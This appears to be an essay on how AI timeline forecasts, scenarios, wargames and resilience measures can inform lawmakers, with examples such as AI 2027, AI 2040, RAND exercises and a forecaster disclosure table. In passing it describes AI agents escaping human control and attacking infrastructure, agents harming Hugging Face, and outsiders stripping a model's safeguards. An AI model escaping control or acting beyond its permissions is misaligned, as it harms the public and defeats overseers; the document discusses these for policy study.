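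In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good data, and in 2027 the leading one gambles on a giant training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and cheap, modestly capable AI spreads through daily life. In the other, it succeeds, and a rival publishes a comparable model. Outsiders remove that model's safeguards, and a wave of ransomware hits small companies and local governments. A minister who expects slow progress would learn that she should still protect local governments from ransomware.

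Readers can also discard parts of a set of scenarios as evidence arrives. "Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026, but METR concluded that autumn that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. "Plateau" did better in describing AI that improves enormously on narrow tasks that software can check and much less on others. This resembles the gap between AI's successes in mathematics and OpenAI's figures for ordinary research.

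A set of scenarios may still steer readers towards particular probabilities. In the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, AI progress slows by 2030 in two, continues in two, and takes off in one. A reader who treats the five as equally likely gives take-off a 20 percent chance. If the office had added a second take-off scenario, the same reader would have given it 33 percent.

No published study appears to have tested whether people who read several scenarios still settle on one. They could easily choose the middle one because it seems moderate, or one that suits their existing plans. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Researchers could test this by randomly giving civil servants one scenario or five, then asking how likely they think each future is and which policies they would fund.

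The British office says that departments have used its earlier set of scenarios widely to test policies. This shows demand for the scenarios, but not that they improved the policies. The office wrote them in 2023 and published them only in April 2025, a long delay for a subject that changes this quickly. The Centre for Future Generations itself wants governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, which would help readers judge how seriously to take each scenario.

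### Running a bill through a detailed future

The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter use of stories, called scenario scrutiny. An advocate tries to write a plausible future in which her policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their own interests. If she can't write the story, that counts heavily against the policy, but writing it only meets a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit to be considered for a contract.

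The group's main example is a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim need not prove carelessness. The group imagines Congress passing the law in 2026 and then follows the events of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do research 50 times as fast, is unsure whether it can trust the system, and is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. Continuing to use Agent-4 could mean losing control of it, but shutting it down would give up the lead. The group doesn't see how liability would change that choice. A company that expects either to win the race or to lose everything has little reason to fear a lawsuit, and if AI takes over, there will be no courts to enforce the law.

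The group accepts two replies. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reject the scenario, because courts would still exist in the future she fears. Someone else might defend liability as one useful part of a larger package. The group then suggests finding a future in which the law does matter, and asking how likely that future is and how much the original scenario had to change to produce it.

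The Hugging Face hack is one such scenario that has already happened. Strict liability could have helped the victim recover its losses and given OpenAI a stronger reason to contain its agents. The same bill therefore does well in one scenario and badly in another, so the result depends on who picks the scenario. A committee considering Senator Hawley's liability proposals could let supporters and opponents each pick one.

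A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that such scenarios also take for granted who has the authority to pause, inspect or overrule. That assumption could be the most useful part of a scenario for a legislator, because a bill has to name the official who holds the authority.

The evidence for the method is one anecdote. While drafting its next scenario, the group wanted to have the United States and China agree to a pause, but realised that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it. Nobody has compared laws that went through this kind of test with laws that did not. The group also acknowledges that a busy policymaker needs a short list of ideas as well as a story.

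### AI 2040 and the cost of advocacy

That next scenario was the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. Companies publish their research, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The two countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence.

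The plan describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Adoption by governments isn't expected, but the plan presents the effects that would follow adoption as predictions. This is the kind of conditional forecast that Sarma and colleagues want, though nobody can check it unless the deal happens. The website's short description calls the work "a detailed forecast and recommendation", so a hurried reader could easily confuse the forecast with the recommendation.

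Combining a forecast with a recommended plan gives forecasters a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to conclude that the plan is both necessary and workable. Three of the new scenario's six authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, also work on the group's timelines. A senator who dislikes international agreements can now dismiss those timelines as part of a campaign. However, many readers had already mistaken *AI 2027* for a recommendation, and the new scenario at least states what its authors want.

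Kokotajlo had earlier told readers of the AI Futures Project's blog that his first priority was being correct and that targeting powerful groups was "maybe third priority". He thought others would do advocacy better. One reader objected that anyone who believed his dates would be urging voters to call Congress. Kokotajlo complained that some people accused him of panicking and others of not panicking enough.

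He has not changed the plan to make it more popular. When it came out, he told Axios that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that would probably not listen. That is some evidence that he means what he recommends, but not that the forecast is accurate. No experiment appears to have measured how much credibility forecasters lose by recommending policies. They could limit that loss by publishing their probabilities before the plan and inviting critics to rerun the model with their own inputs.

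### What happens in an AI exercise

Officials can also experience a scenario by playing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Between 10 and 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. In the first turn, someone attacks drones, driverless vehicles and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are now taking control of factories. The players advise the president after each turn, then look back at their earlier choices.

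The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks. The country could hardly do both, so they asked for a faster way to identify an attacker. They also found measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

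The designers' choice of adversary therefore affects what players learn from a game. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a closed-door game for members of two House committees (CSIS, *Opening Remarks*, 2026). It began with Chinese forces surrounding Taiwan in 2027 while suspected Chinese hackers attacked American ports and railways, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members, said in a statement carried by EIN Presswire that America should gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". He may well have held this view before the game, but casting China as the attacker was unlikely to make anyone favour working with it.

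There is little evidence of how these exercises affect their players. Smith and colleagues relied on notetakers, who recorded what players said but not whether they changed their minds. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten more exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus created with AI.

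CSER, a Cambridge research centre, has collected more direct evidence by surveying players before and after *Intelligence Rising*, its game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 sessions of the game, but reports the facilitators' impressions and describes the evaluation of participants as forthcoming.

Researchers have also studied other ways of making AI risk vivid, such as public talks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it. The audience chose to attend, the study had no comparison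 group, and Soares co-wrote the book.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) offers a better test of immersion. Participants worked with an AI to develop a personalised story about a distant policy risk, and the researchers compared them with people who read a short fixed story. The personalised version shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group. It shifted attitudes to science funding by only 0.16 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 56th percentile.

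The researchers suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, an AI exercise might influence members of Congress less now that many of them have taken sides.

Games can also be too persuasive. PolicyEd notes that the experience of playing can make them compelling evidence for policymakers, but a frightening game doesn't show how likely the crisis is. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls games run by and for the US government "expensive, opaque, and prone to hyperbole". Organisers could measure a game's effect cheaply by randomly choosing which volunteers play now and which play in six months. Before the second group plays, they could compare the two groups' probability estimates and what each group has done about AI.

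### Resilience, and whether there is time for it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would make policy depend much less on dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will end in superintelligence. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

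People who disagree about timelines often support similar measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum at the Capitol in September 2025, funded by the Future of Life Institute and attended by about 80 people, including Representatives Foster and Lieu. Participants largely agreed on "no-regrets" steps that don't depend on a forecast, such as better government planning and more technical knowledge. They probably agreed more easily because none of them had to find money for these steps. The federation then listed specific options, including independent testing of AI and a coordination centre modelled partly on the one for counterterrorism.

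The main objection to robust measures is that institutions take years to build. Sarma and colleagues, who favour such measures, concede that many would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, a centre that Congress authorises in 2027 might still be hiring staff. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, many players also feared that an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as widely as they did in the second turn.

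Kapoor and his colleagues could answer that automated research in 2028 would not transform hospitals or courts that year, because they would still adopt AI slowly. This answer works well for jobs and public services but less well for hacking, since Hugging Face did not need to adopt OpenAI's agents to be harmed by them. Some resilience measures are also quick. A water company, for example, can install backup controls without waiting for a new agency.

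Forecasts still matter in some decisions. Suppose a government has time for only one measure and scores that measure's net benefit in two possible futures.

| Measure | AGI takes more than three years | AGI arrives within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff to test AI | 4 | 8 |
| Hire the same staff, but too late to help much with early AGI | 4 | 1 |
| Strictly limit AI research | −10 | 30 |

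If *q* is the chance of AGI within three years, hiring staff is worth 4 + 4*q* on average and the strict limit is worth −10 + 40*q*. The limit is better when *q* is above about 39 percent, or above about 33 percent if the staff would arrive too late. A lawmaker who gives early AGI a 10 percent chance should hire the staff whether or not they would arrive in time, and one who gives it 60 percent should prefer the limit. Hiring is safe in both futures, but a lawmaker who always chooses it ignores the forecast even when the evidence is strong. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting at once and favouring the measures governments can finish soonest.

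### What a forecaster should put on one page

Whichever method lawmakers use, they need forecasts that they can compare and check. The entries below are for an invented forecaster.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AI does over half of the research at a leading company, in hours of human work, according to an outside auditor |
| Full range | 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 50 percent by 2030 and 85 percent by 2045, if no government slows AI down |
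| Track record | 40 year-ahead forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.14, and no resolved forecasts about AGI |
| Funding | Most of her budget comes from a foundation that supports a pause, and she owns no shares in AI companies |
| What would change her mind | If the audited share is under 20 percent at the end of 2027, she will move her median at least two years later |

Some forecasters already disclose the limits of their forecasts. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute reported that about 20 people took part in a workshop on AI policy forecasts, and that only five or six answered each question on average. They told readers that the results had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

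The funding entry should also cover other connections to the companies a bill would regulate. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, disclosed that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report, which people then checked and revised. A senator might reasonably ask about this, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

Forecasters most often leave out the last row. Filling it in commits the forecaster before she knows the result, so she can't later explain away an inconvenient one, and the office learns when to call her again. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested putting a running record of the project's forecasts on the front page. With that record, Sriram Krishnan could have seen the median change before Marcus told everyone that the scenario had been postponed.
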